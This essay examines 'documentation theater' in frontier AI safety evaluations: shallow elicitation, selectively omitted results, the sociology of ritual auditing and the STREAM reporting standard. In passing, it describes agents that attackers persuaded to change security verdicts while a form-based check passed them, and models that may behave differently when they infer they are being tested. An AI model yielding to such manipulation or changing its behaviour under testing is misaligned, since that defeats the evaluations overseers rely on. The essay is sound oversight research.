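# Documentation theater in process-based AI assessment standards

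## What documentation theater is

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, and they publish documents about the results. Documentation theater occurs when a developer meets every procedural and reporting requirement on paper, but the tests were shallow or the documents omit unfavorable results. It is especially a problem for process-based standards, which specify how a developer plans, runs and reports its tests but let the developer choose the tests.

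### Tests, thresholds and reports

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. One common kind asks the model what went wrong in a laboratory experiment with a virus, on the theory that a model that answers like a trained virologist could coach someone without that training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as a key component of the safety policies that AI companies have adopted.

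Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model as planned. A developer's policy usually names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of these policies, quotes one developer's procedure, in which the developer runs preliminary tests and, if those can't rule out proficiency in something hazardous, runs deeper ones to find out whether the model has reached the threshold. The release can go ahead on schedule if the model is found to be below the threshold; otherwise the developer faces delay and expense. Most of the people who run the tests and write them up work for the company that would bear that expense.

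A score alone doesn't settle which side of the threshold a model is on, because the score depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. This work is called elicitation, and it includes rewriting the prompts, giving the model tools, allowing repeated attempts, and training it further on the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from early cybersecurity testing. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that provides a model with tools and organizes its steps, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The 5% score was a result of under-elicitation, which means testing that produces a score far below what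 the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found that differences in elicitation changed the results on certain agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

Good elicitation requires its own experimental procedure. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the test questions into three sets: a few for exploration, a large share (typically 70–80%) for tuning prompts and settings, and a last set that nobody looks at until the final run. Evaluators who barely tune understate the model's ability, but scoring on the same questions they tuned on can overstate it. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also wants evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected.

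The developer then writes up its tests in a model report, which some companies call a model card or system card. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes publishing pre-release results this way as common practice, and adds that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some sharing of risk information. Nearly everyone outside the company can see the tests only through the model report. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on the released product, but they usually can't get the version without safeguards, which best shows the capabilities available to a user who defeats them.

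### Rules for the procedure

A vehicle crash test is a prescribed test. The regulator fixes the speed, barrier, dummy and pass mark, and every manufacturer runs the same trial. A manufacturer can design its car around the test, but it can't substitute an easier one.

There is no equivalent of a crash test for measuring whether an AI model would help someone make biological weapons. New models come out every few months, and benchmarks become too easy to tell them apart. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Standard-setters have therefore written rules about process. NIST's own draft offers voluntary practices in three stages, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarizes as defining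 objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. Evaluators who follow all three stages still choose which benchmark to use.

The example with the most legal weight is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the AI Act. They must always assess four risks, as listed by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. They choose which tests to use for each. They must send the EU's AI Office a model report that covers how they ran and scored their evaluations and how they elicited the model's capabilities, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. *Indicator Elicitation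 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, summarizes the rule for elicitation: it must be at least state of the art and match what potential misusers could manage. Developers may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable by criteria that they wrote and justified themselves.

The list is demanding, but a developer can complete every item on it and still run a weak test. Standards that cover only reporting are deliberately narrower. McCaslin and colleagues write that a model report can comply with theirs even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders get the information they need to see the flaws.

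### Shallow elicitation and missing results

Documentation theater takes two forms, and they have different causes.

With shallow elicitation, the developer runs the tests it reports, but without the effort needed to bring out a dangerous ability. It may use one prompt, allow one attempt, leave out tools that an attacker would have, or test only the version with safeguards on, which refuses half the questions. The report can still be truthful, because "We elicited the model with prompt engineering and tool use" accurately describes both an afternoon's work and two months' work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the policy it quotes half marks on this point because the developer listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as its methods but offered no empirical argument that they would match a real attacker's efforts.

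A developer can leave out results even when the testing itself may have been excellent. It runs several tests, or one test under several conditions, and publishes what came out well. It can omit a whole test, or something smaller, such as the best run when it reports only an average, or the score with tools when the score without tools looks better. The EU's rule against this requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding" the risks, but the developer is the first judge of what is relevant. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the incentive for developers in safety-critical fields to suppress records of danger, since others would use those records to hold them accountable. Developers have this incentive unless someone requires documentation and scrutinizes it.

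A developer that suspects a test would go badly, and so never runs it, is doing a bit of both.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) probably gives the closest scholarly description of documentation theater. It warns that organizations can use disclosure to create "the symbols of compliance" without reducing any risk, and it contrasts paperwork that teams use to work out problems with paperwork they fill in afterwards to check a box. Sociologists of organizations have an older word, decoupling, for a lasting gap between formal procedures and actual work.

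### Fraud, error, immature methods and safety-washing

Documentation theater differs from fraud in that it doesn't require a lie. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen deliberately manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, and that Merck purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. By contrast, every sentence in a theatrical model report can be true, and everyone who worked on it can believe in it. The distinction is harder to draw for missing results than for shallow elicitation. A team commits fraud if it drops a score because it was bad and then assures a regulator that the report is complete, but not if it drops the score because it sincerely thinks the test was broken.

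Testers also make ordinary mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators may unknowingly run a degraded copy of a model, for instance because someone misconfigured the template that formats its input, and that the summary scores may not reveal this. Testers who find such a bug will fix it and rerun the test. It is suspicious when errors repeatedly favor the convenient result, or when testers fully investigate an oddly high score but don't investigate an oddly low one.

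Immature methods are harder to tell from theater, since they too lead to reports that establish little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that tests of the present kind can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited all its capabilities. Even the most sincere developer faces that limit. Whether a report is theater therefore depends on what the developer could have done with existing methods and on what it claims. If it used the good methods available and writes plainly that they can't exclude the capability, its report is weak evidence but not theater. If it had stronger methods and didn't use them, or if it presents a weak test as a confident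 "below threshold", the immaturity of the science doesn't excuse the report.

Safety-washing is a broader charge than documentation theater. It means presenting an activity as a contribution to safety when it contributes little, and a company can do that with a research program or a slogan even when no standard applies. Documentation theater requires a requirement to satisfy. It needs no audience beyond the regulator, and a developer can do it in an appendix without boasting.

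"Documentation theater" is a descriptive label with no settled definition. Some writers on AI compliance apply it to technical files that describe an idealized version of a product. The similar term "evaluation theater" has been used in print for a different problem. *Evaluation Theater* studies AI agents in a simulated security-operations system, where an automatic gate checked whether an agent's answer had formally addressed the evidence. Across eight models, agents changed their verdicts 144 times for legitimate reasons and 49 times because an attacker had persuaded them. The gate gave all 193 a perfect score and blocked none of them. This shows how a check on form can pass sound and unsound work equally well, an idea that also applies to developers' reports, though the paper does not study them.

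### A likelihood-ratio test

A model report is theatrical to the degree that it would read the same whether or not the model is dangerous. As a formula:

L = P(reported "below threshold" | dangerous) / P(reported "below threshold" | not dangerous)

The vertical bar means "given that", and "dangerous" means that the model really does have the capability at the level of the threshold. The top of the fraction is the chance that this developer's whole process, from choosing the tests to deciding what to print, would end in a reassuring report about a dangerous model. The bottom is the chance that it would do so for a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, a reader who knows L should multiply the odds of danger by it:

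odds of danger after the report = odds of danger before × L

A report with a likelihood ratio (L) of 0.1 cuts the odds tenfold, while one with L = 1 leaves them unchanged, so the reader learns nothing. The gate in *Evaluation Theater* had an L of exactly 1.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same ratio to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from a model. If a procedure provokes harmful output equally often from safe and unsafe models, its failure to do so is no evidence that a model is safe, even if it normally succeeds nine times in ten. Kaur also points out that relabeling, aggregating or reformatting a result can't add evidence that the test didn't produce. A better template in a reporting standard can therefore help readers find the evidence that exists, but it can't compensate for a shallow test.

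A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a report is theater. One of Kaur's examples is a benchmark of 520 prompts on which the model produces nothing harmful. If the question is whether the model's true rate of harmful output is 1 in 1,000 or half that, this result has a ratio of 0.77, which is barely evidence, even though the developer took no shortcuts. If the question is whether the rate is 1 in 100 or half that, the same result cuts the odds of the higher rate more than tenfold. A report's ratio should therefore be compared with the ratio it would have had if the developer had used the available methods and published everything. The gap between the two is theater, and any remaining weakness is due to the limits of the science.

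### An invented example

The numbers here are made up. Suppose that before reading anything, a regulator gives a new model a 30% chance of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 harmless.

The first example is a developer that works hard to elicit a model's capabilities and publishes what it finds. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold, and a harmless model has a 95% chance, with the other 5% being false alarms.

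- Dangerous models reported "below threshold": 300 × 0.10 = 30
- Harmless models reported "below threshold": 700 × 0.95 = 665
- Share of such reports that describe a dangerous model: 30 / (30 + 665) = 4.3%

The ratio L is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11. The report alone lowers the regulator's probability from 30% to about 4%.

If the elicitation were shallow, the test would miss what most dangerous models can do, and 85% of them would score below the threshold, as would 97% of the harmless ones.

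- Dangerous: 300 × 0.85 = 255
- Harmless: 700 × 0.97 = 679
- Share dangerous: 255 / (255 + 679) = 27.3%

L is 0.88, so the report should move the regulator's estimate only from 30% to 27%, which makes it nearly useless. The shallow test also produces fewer false alarms than the strong one, which people inside the company could easily mistake for a sign of quality.

Finally, suppose a developer runs three strong, independent tests and publishes only one "below threshold" result, if it gets any. As before, each test has a 10% chance of giving that result for a dangerous model and a 95% chance for a harmless one. The chance that all three tests catch a dangerous model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance that at least one misses it and gives the developer a result to publish is 0.271. With a harmless model, the developer would have nothing to publish only if all three tests gave false alarms,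 and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

- Dangerous: 300 × 0.271 = 81
- Harmless: 700 × 0.9999 = 700
- Share dangerous: 81 / (81 + 700) = 10.4%

The correct figure is about 10%, but the regulator doesn't know about the other two tests. The report it receives describes one strong test with a good result and is identical to what the first developer would have written, so the regulator concludes that the figure is 4%.

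Even the 10% is an average over very different cases. Of those 81 dangerous models, about 73 scored above the threshold on two tests out of three. A regulator who saw all three of those scores would put the chance of danger at about 94%. More tests make the selection worse: with ten to choose from, the correct figure after one published success rises to 22%, because a developer with enough tries nearly always has something favorable to print. (Independence is a generous assumption. Tests of one model by one team tend to miss the same things, and then extra tries help the selective developer less.)

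All three reports could satisfy the same checklist, because each developer can truthfully state the model version, the number of questions, the scoring method, the elicitation techniques, the margin of error and the threshold. If the checklist requires enough detail on elicitation, an expert may be able to recognize the shallow test from its description. An expert couldn't detect the selective reporting this way, because everything in that report describes a strong test that really took place.

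In a real assessment, someone has to measure the rate that the example set at 10% or 85%. Kaur proposes doing this with a positive control, in which the developer runs the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and counts how often the procedure brings it out. Even this can overstate how well the test works, because the model under evaluation may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost none publish the rate.

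## The view that verification turns into ritual

If almost no laboratory publishes how often its procedure brings out a known capability, a regulator could require the figure. One school of thought, mostly sociologists and scholars of accounting and law, would expect little from such a requirement. They would expect developers to learn to produce the figure as they learned to produce the rest of the report. They also doubt that drafting the requirement better would help much, because an organization can carry out, purely for show, any procedure that an outsider can check.

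The main writers behind this view studied schools, hospitals, universities, employers and company accounts. Applying their work to an AI company's evaluation team means extrapolating from those cases, sometimes quite far.

### Checking the controls instead of the work

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the view its best-known form in *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999). He asked why Britain and North America had added medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits to financial ones since the early 1980s. He traced the growth to political demands for accountability and control.

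The argument starts from the limits of direct inspection. A ministry can't watch every operation in every hospital, and its officials lack the expertise to judge what they would see. It therefore requires each hospital to control its own work and then checks the hospital's system for doing so, which Power calls "control of control".

This changes what auditors look at. They ask whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing surgical deaths, whether the committee met, and whether someone signed the minutes. They usually can't tell how good the surgeons are, and their job doesn't include finding out.

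Because auditors can examine only what leaves a record, the hospital then adapts. Its managers create records, appoint people to keep them, and restate the hospital's aims in measurable terms. By the time the auditors arrive, managers have built much of what the audit will cover. Power came to believe that this step, in which organizations set up control systems and reporting structures in order to be inspected, drives the whole process (*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, 2019).

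An audit opinion is typically short, standardized and favorable, so it reassures the public but gives people nothing to argue about. An article in The Independent on the growth of auditing described a "comforting illusion" that people can understand and manage things that may be beyond control. If an audited body fails, critics tend to blame that particular audit and call for a stricter one, so failures seldom lead people to doubt auditing itself.

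The EU's Code of Practice has much the same structure, since the AI Office mostly receives the developer's own account of its tests and risks. An official can easily confirm that the report has a section on elicitation, but it is far harder to tell whether the engineers would have found a dangerous ability if the model had one. Developers therefore have a reason to hire people who write well for officials. Power's argument applies less to the Code's requirement for random samples of inputs and outputs, because those samples are part of the work itself.

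### Two ways for an audit to go wrong

Power thought that audits of this kind tend to have one of two results. The organization may keep the audit apart from the work. A few administrators deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, and the ritual takes up some salaries and meetings but doesn't harm the work. Or the audit may change the work for the worse, which Power called colonization. People start doing what scores well and spend less time and money on things the auditors can't record.

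In an AI company, the first outcome would mean that a policy team writes the model report from whatever the evaluation team hands over, while the evaluators go on testing as they see fit. This wouldn't make the tests worse, but it would be more harmful than in a university department, because a regulator may allow a release based on the report.

Colonization would damage the tests by steering evaluators towards work that is easy to document. Suppose an evaluation team can spend a month either on a 500-question benchmark or on having two virologists probe the model freely. The benchmark produces a score, a margin of error and a comparison with the previous model. The virologists produce a long memo full of judgment calls. If the template has boxes for the benchmark's numbers but no place for the memo, the team will probably choose the benchmark, even if the virologists were more likely to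 find something. The process standard would then have made the testing weaker than it was with no standard.

### Ceremony in good faith

Verification can turn into ritual without anyone being dishonest. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how a gap between official procedures and actual work can last for years among people who all mean well.

They began by observing that organizations need legitimacy as well as results. When outsiders can easily judge an organization's product, its survival depends largely on that product. Customers and governments can inspect every car, for example, but "legal action cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate." Schools, government agencies, and research and development units use uncertain methods and produce things that are hard to appraise, so they survive by having the departments, professionals and procedures that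 everyone expects. A sick worker must see a doctor who follows accepted medical practice, but whether the treatment works matters less. A large defense contractor may get paid for following the agreed procedures even if the weapon is no good.

Close inspection threatens such an organization because it would record every inefficiency and inconsistency. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations respond by decoupling, in which managers hand the work to professionals without closely supervising them, set vague goals, and let performance data disappear. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement.

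A "logic of confidence" holds the organization together. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly and considers it rude to check. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments also accept credentials at face value, because this is more stable than inspecting. Meyer and Rowan insist that this good faith is "in no way fraudulent", and they think it may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall.

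A dangerous capability evaluation is very hard to judge from outside. Nobody buys it, and if it misses something, the failure may come to light months later or never. The logic of confidence could easily apply here. The executive in charge of the release might trust the evaluation lead and not ask how many prompts the team tried. The evaluation lead might trust the contractor who recruited the experts and not ask how carefully they graded the answers. The regulator would need expertise and courage to question any of them. Each act of trust is reasonable, but together they could let a shallow test through.

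The detection rate from a positive control, a test on a model known to have the property in question, is comparable to a hospital's cure rate. Meyer and Rowan's theory would explain why published reports omit this rate, but so would the cost of building a suitable reference model or the secrecy around it. The theory alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Following the rules to no purpose

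Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, divided decoupling into two kinds. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule but doesn't follow it. In means-ends decoupling, the organization follows the rule, often scrupulously, but the activity has little to do with the goal.

They argue that means-ends decoupling is becoming more common. As outsiders track organizations more closely, ignoring a rule gets riskier, so organizations comply and hire staff to handle compliance. If the goal is imprecise and its link to the activity is uncertain, nothing corrects the activity when it stops serving the goal. Power adopts this idea and describes the audit society as means-ends decoupling on a very large scale, in which collecting and measuring data become ends in themselves.

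Policy-practice decoupling would occur if an AI developer's policy promised to fine-tune each model before testing, but the team ran out of time and skipped it. Anyone with the logs could prove the omission. In means-ends decoupling, the team fine-tunes the model, records everything, and gets a clean score on a benchmark. An auditor with full access would find that the developer had kept every promise, even though nobody has established how the benchmark relates to real attacks.

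Means-ends decoupling is a harder problem for a process-based standard than a gap between policy and practice. Stricter enforcement can close that gap, but it only makes a developer carry out a badly chosen test more faithfully. Testing for dangerous capabilities also closely fits Bromley and Powell's conditions for means-ends decoupling, because "could this model help someone cause a catastrophe?" is an imprecise question and it is uncertain how the available tests bear on it.

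### Symbolic and cosmetic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how a regulated industry can end up defining what the law requires of it. Her main case, summarized in *Working Law* (2016), was employment discrimination in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate but doesn't specify what compliance involves. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures, which became standard among respectable employers. Judges then began to treat these structures as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman calls such structures symbolic. They can do good, but an employer gets the legal benefit even if they don't.

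The same thing could happen to the Code of Practice. The leading developers have most of the knowledge of what its "state of the art" rule for elicitation means in practice. If they all settle on a month of prompt engineering and a few standard tools, officials may come to accept that as the state of the art because everyone does it. A developer could then defend weak testing by citing common practice, without any change to the Code's wording.

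Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, put more emphasis on self-interest in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often treats a company more leniently if it has an internal compliance program, for example by allowing a lower fine if the company is convicted. Krawiec found little evidence that these programs reduce misconduct. Courts and regulators have trouble telling an effective program from a cosmetic one, so a company can get the leniency with a cheaper program that doesn't deter misconduct. The lawyers and consultants who design the programs also profit from them, so they have little reason to object.

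Krawiec's mechanism doesn't depend on myth or good faith. It would apply to an AI developer to the extent that a complete model report lowers the developer's legal risk and readers can't tell a strong test from a weak one. A developer in that position gains no legal benefit from the second month of elicitation. It might still do the work because its staff care about the answer, or because it fears being responsible for a disaster.

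### Why a better rule might not help

Together, these mechanisms suggest that an item in a report loses its value as evidence once someone requires it. In an invented example, 80% of careful evaluation teams keep a detailed log of every prompt they tried, and so do 20% of careless teams. A regulator who sees a log can multiply the odds that the team is careful by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The regulator therefore makes logs compulsory. Now all the careful teams submit one, and 95% of the careless teams submit one that passes. The multiplier falls to 1.00 / 0.95, or about 1.05.

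The regulator can ask for more, such as timestamps or a second reviewer's signature, but the same thing may happen again, producing a longer report with about as much evidence as the short one. Power describes a related cycle, in which strong objections to crude records create pressure to design better ones.

This result depends on the 95% figure. If only 10% of careless teams could produce an acceptable log, the multiplier after the rule would be 1.00 / 0.10 = 10, which is better than before because a missing log would now strongly suggest carelessness. The ritual view therefore depends on the empirical assumption that nearly everything a regulator can write into a standard is easy to imitate, or becomes so once companies have helped decide what counts. The sociology makes that assumption plausible but doesn't rule out items that are hard to imitate. Raw transcripts, for instance, might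 be much harder to produce without doing the work than a description of the method.

### How good the evidence is

Maltby begins *There is no such thing as audit society* by acknowledging that the idea of the audit society has been extraordinarily successful for academic work on audit. The evidence for the idea is weaker than that success might suggest. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three weaknesses that critics had raised.

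One objection is that Power's thesis relies heavily on Britain, where governments had spent years imposing financial discipline on hospitals, schools and universities, often against the wishes of the people who worked there. AI evaluators are mostly engineers and scientists at private companies, and many of them designed the tests they now have to document, so they may not respond as British doctors and lecturers did.

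Critics also objected that the thesis tends to "sample on the dependent variable". That is, it draws on cases in which auditing had bad effects. Such cases can show that verification sometimes turns into ritual, but they can't show how often, because nobody counted the audits that worked. This is a serious problem for the strong claim that procedural standards drift into ritual however their authors write them. A single standard that reliably improved the work would refute it, and a collection of failures was never likely to include one. (The failures can be grave, as with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft.)

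The other writers only partly fill the gap. Meyer and Rowan's article is theoretical and ends with a list of possible studies. Edelman's work is stronger here, since she and her colleagues examined large samples of employers and court opinions, but it concerns how judges treat grievance procedures, which is fairly different from how officials read a technical report.

The third objection was that Power had explained why organizations adopt audits but not how these effects persist. If audits are so bad for the work, it is odd that the people doing the work keep extending them. Power tries to answer this objection in his 2019 article, and he changes his thesis in ways that matter for AI.

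### How people come to believe the record

Power builds his explanation on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone trace a figure in a company's accounts back to the original transaction. Staff produce what he calls primary traces, which are simplified, standardized records of what they did. Others then add these up into an account of the organization's performance, and outsiders may compress that account into ratings. In an AI company, the primary traces would be prompt logs and graders' score sheets, the account would be the model report, and the ratings would be reviewers' grades for developers' safety policies.

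The model has three stages. In the first, people produce the records because they have to, consider them crude, and may cheat. In the second, as the routine becomes established, they stop rejecting the records and start trying to improve them. In the third, they treat the records as the facts of their performance and look for new places to apply the method, even if it does nothing for the original goal.

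Power illustrates this with a story he calls "stylized but not entirely fictional". A company's chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her work has helped him. She is pleased and thinks no more of it. Then her university has to report the impact of its research, and her dean encourages her to turn the email into a case study. She thinks the exercise is silly, but her case study gets the top score, the dean congratulates her, and colleagues begin asking for her advice. Soon she is soliciting such emails and editing them for the inspectors.

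An AI evaluator could go the same way. She might at first find the report's elicitation section laughably thin, then help redesign it, and some years later say that elicitation is finished when she means that the section is written. Nobody has documented such a case at an AI company, but a reporting standard might change its early critics in this way.

Power also lists conditions that speed the process up or slow it down. People resist records less when the records fit their existing work. Airline pilots accept checklists because pilots usually help design them, and because a tick both guides the work and records it, though checklists have had a more uneven history in surgery. A requirement unconnected to the work invites box-ticking. Fear of blame leads people to document far more than anyone asked for. Specialists inside the company also matter. A risk manager backed by a powerful board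 can embed her records everywhere, while a diversity officer may produce only attendance certificates from a half-day course.

AI evaluators already log prompts and scores, so a standard requiring them fits their work well and should lead to little outright faking. In Power's model, though, people reach the uncritical last stage sooner when a standard fits well. Fear of blame is plainly present and would favor very long reports.

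### When the record helps

The largest change in the 2019 article is that Power no longer treats audit trails as bad in themselves. An abstract value such as sustainability does not affect what an organization does until someone turns it into routines and records. Doing so always puts the value at risk, because people may come to care about the record instead, but without a record the value may get no attention.

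His example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Companies responded defensively by documenting their internal controls far beyond what the law required. Much of this work was box-checking, but over time it made internal controls publicly visible, which they had not been before, and produced a new class of facts about whether they worked.

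Elicitation might benefit in the same way. Without a standard, the evaluation team and whoever controls the computing budget settle between themselves how much effort goes into it. Once the report must describe that effort, the head of the team can point to an embarrassing blank in the report and ask for another month. This could happen even if most of the section is boilerplate.

The revision makes the theory more believable but less useful for prediction. If audit trails can either strip a value of its substance or give it practical effect, a regulator needs to know which will happen, but Power's conditions mostly concern how quickly people embrace the records. He offers his propositions as hypotheses to test. He also doubts that critical reflection would ever disappear entirely, so an evaluator could keep objecting that the section is too thin.

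### What the view predicts for AI reports

The original, pessimistic version makes predictions that published reports and the conduct of developers can bear out or contradict:

- Reports from different companies will come to share headings and vocabulary, while the testing behind them continues to differ widely. Meyer and Rowan expect exactly this of organizations that answer to the same outside expectations.
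- Reports will grow longer mainly by describing procedures, such as who reviewed what and which methods the team used. Figures that show how likely the test was to catch a dangerous model will remain scarce.
- When a standard adds a requirement, a matching section will appear promptly and will soon read much the same from one model to the next.
- Testing effort will shift towards whatever produces a clean score.
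- Regulators will rarely send a report back, and unfavorable results will rarely change a decision about a release.

The last of these is the weakest test, because the same pattern would appear if the models were below their thresholds and the reports were good. It would count heavily against the view if, for example, an outsider used a detail in a published report to show that a test was too weak and the developer then reran the test properly, or if a developer published a result that prevented a launch when it could have left the result out.

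Immature science could produce several of the same symptoms as ritual, especially the missing figures. The way to distinguish the two explanations is to see how developers respond to a better method that they can easily afford. If immaturity was the problem, they should adopt the method fairly quickly and publish the results, including unfavorable ones. If the reports have become ritual, developers will keep using the old method as long as its results satisfy readers.

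## The view that well-designed reports expose weak testing

The ritual view assumes that a careless team can imitate almost anything a regulator requires. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM reporting standard, are more hopeful. They tried to design a standard that a developer could meet only by publishing something informative, mainly by replacing vague questions with narrow ones. For example, instead of asking "Does it describe how the test was developed?", they would ask what experience the question-writers had in the field and whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key.

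On this view, documentation theater is largely a problem of how a report's questions are drafted, because narrow questions leave less room for statements that are true but misleading. A developer can answer a vague question by calling its process rigorous, whatever that process was. If the question is whether anyone independent reviewed the answers, the developer has to write yes, write no, or leave a visible gap. A truthful no reveals a weakness to the reader, and answering yes falsely is fraud, which should deter people who would write a flattering summary but wouldn't sign a false statement.

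### What STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues published the first version of STREAM in August 2025. It has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set scoring method) for chemical and biological capabilities. The team sent drafts to 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people grade two recent model reports with a near-final version, to check whether different graders reached similar conclusions.

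| Group | Criteria | A typical question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out? |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and did anyone check it? |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version did the developer test, with which safeguards active? |
| Model performance | 3 | How large is the margin of error, and over how many runs? |
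| Baseline performance | 5 | How did human experts score, and how long did they have? |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What result would have changed the conclusion? |

Some criteria apply only to tests with human graders and others only to tests without a human comparison, so no single test has to meet all 28.

Each criterion has a "minimum" level, which earns half a point, and a "full credit" level, which earns one point. To meet the minimum for elicitation, a developer must list how it prompted the model, how it sampled answers, and which tools and scaffolding it provided. A developer could produce that list after an afternoon's work. For full credit, it must also describe how it designed the prompts, what data it used for any fine-tuning, and the limits it set on time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). McCaslin and colleagues consider a report too thin for independent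 scrutiny if it falls short of full credit on any criterion. They still give half a point for meeting the minimum, to recognize honest but incomplete efforts.

All of this has to appear in the model report itself. If a benchmark's designers published human expert scores but the developer leaves them out of the report, the developer gets no credit for them.

Since STREAM grades only the reporting, a developer that describes a weak test in full detail gets full marks. Admitting an omission can also earn full credit. One criterion covers results under alternative conditions, such as different tools, and a developer that tried none can satisfy it by saying so and explaining why. Another requires the developer to state whether it registered its interpretation in advance, and "we did not" is an acceptable answer. This makes sense for a standard meant to inform readers, because these admissions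 are informative. But a regulator who turned the STREAM score into a pass mark would reward a developer that admits to weak testing as highly as one that tests well.

The standard also doesn't fully cover red-teaming, in which people probe a model freely for dangerous behavior, or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A company could therefore get a perfect STREAM score with more than half of its evidence unexamined.

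Some requirements also apply only in certain circumstances. For instance, a developer must disclose any change it made to someone else's test, but McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer should have disclosed something and didn't.

Grading reports also takes judgment. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three companies' reports and found seven criteria that none of the reports met. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests independently, then all three met to settle differences, and they sent their findings to the companies for comment. They still expected reasonable people to disagree with some of the grades.

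As of January 2026, McCaslin and colleagues offered only the chemical and biological edition. Two of them work at GovAI, an AI governance research organization. In its summary of the year's research, GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that its researchers "proposed" the standard and mentions no developer that has adopted it. Later work is broader in scope. *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, is a general format for reporting AI evaluations, with a monitoring tool that looks for gaps across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

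### How one detail can expose a weak test

OpenAI's report on its o3 model illustrates the optimists' view. The report included a virology test on which o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested that the new model was no better at troubleshooting laboratory work. The report also stated that each question had a single correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to pick out every correct choice. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

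Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, so it could no longer separate the two models. OpenAI hadn't broken any rule, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out. But knowing the format gave readers a reason to doubt the tie, which they wouldn't have had if the report had given only the test's name and score.

The detail was useful because an expert read it and someone could rerun the test on a released model. STREAM provides information for such readers but doesn't ensure that a report will have any.

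### Thresholds fixed before testing

A developer that decides what a score means after seeing it can usually find a reason not to worry. It might say that the questions were too academic or that the human experts were tired. To prevent this, the developer can write down beforehand which results would put the model above the threshold, and either publish the statement or give it to an outsider. Each of those results is a falsification condition, because it would force the developer to give up its conclusion that the model is below the threshold.

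In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the British and American governments' AI testing institutes that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five things happen. Two of the five are that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. If three of the five happen and the developer doesn't raise the rating, anyone who has the original statement can see that the developer changed its mind.

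Fixing the threshold in advance mainly exposes developers that explain away bad results. It does nothing about shallow elicitation and may even encourage it, because a team that wants to stay below the threshold then has more to gain from a low score.

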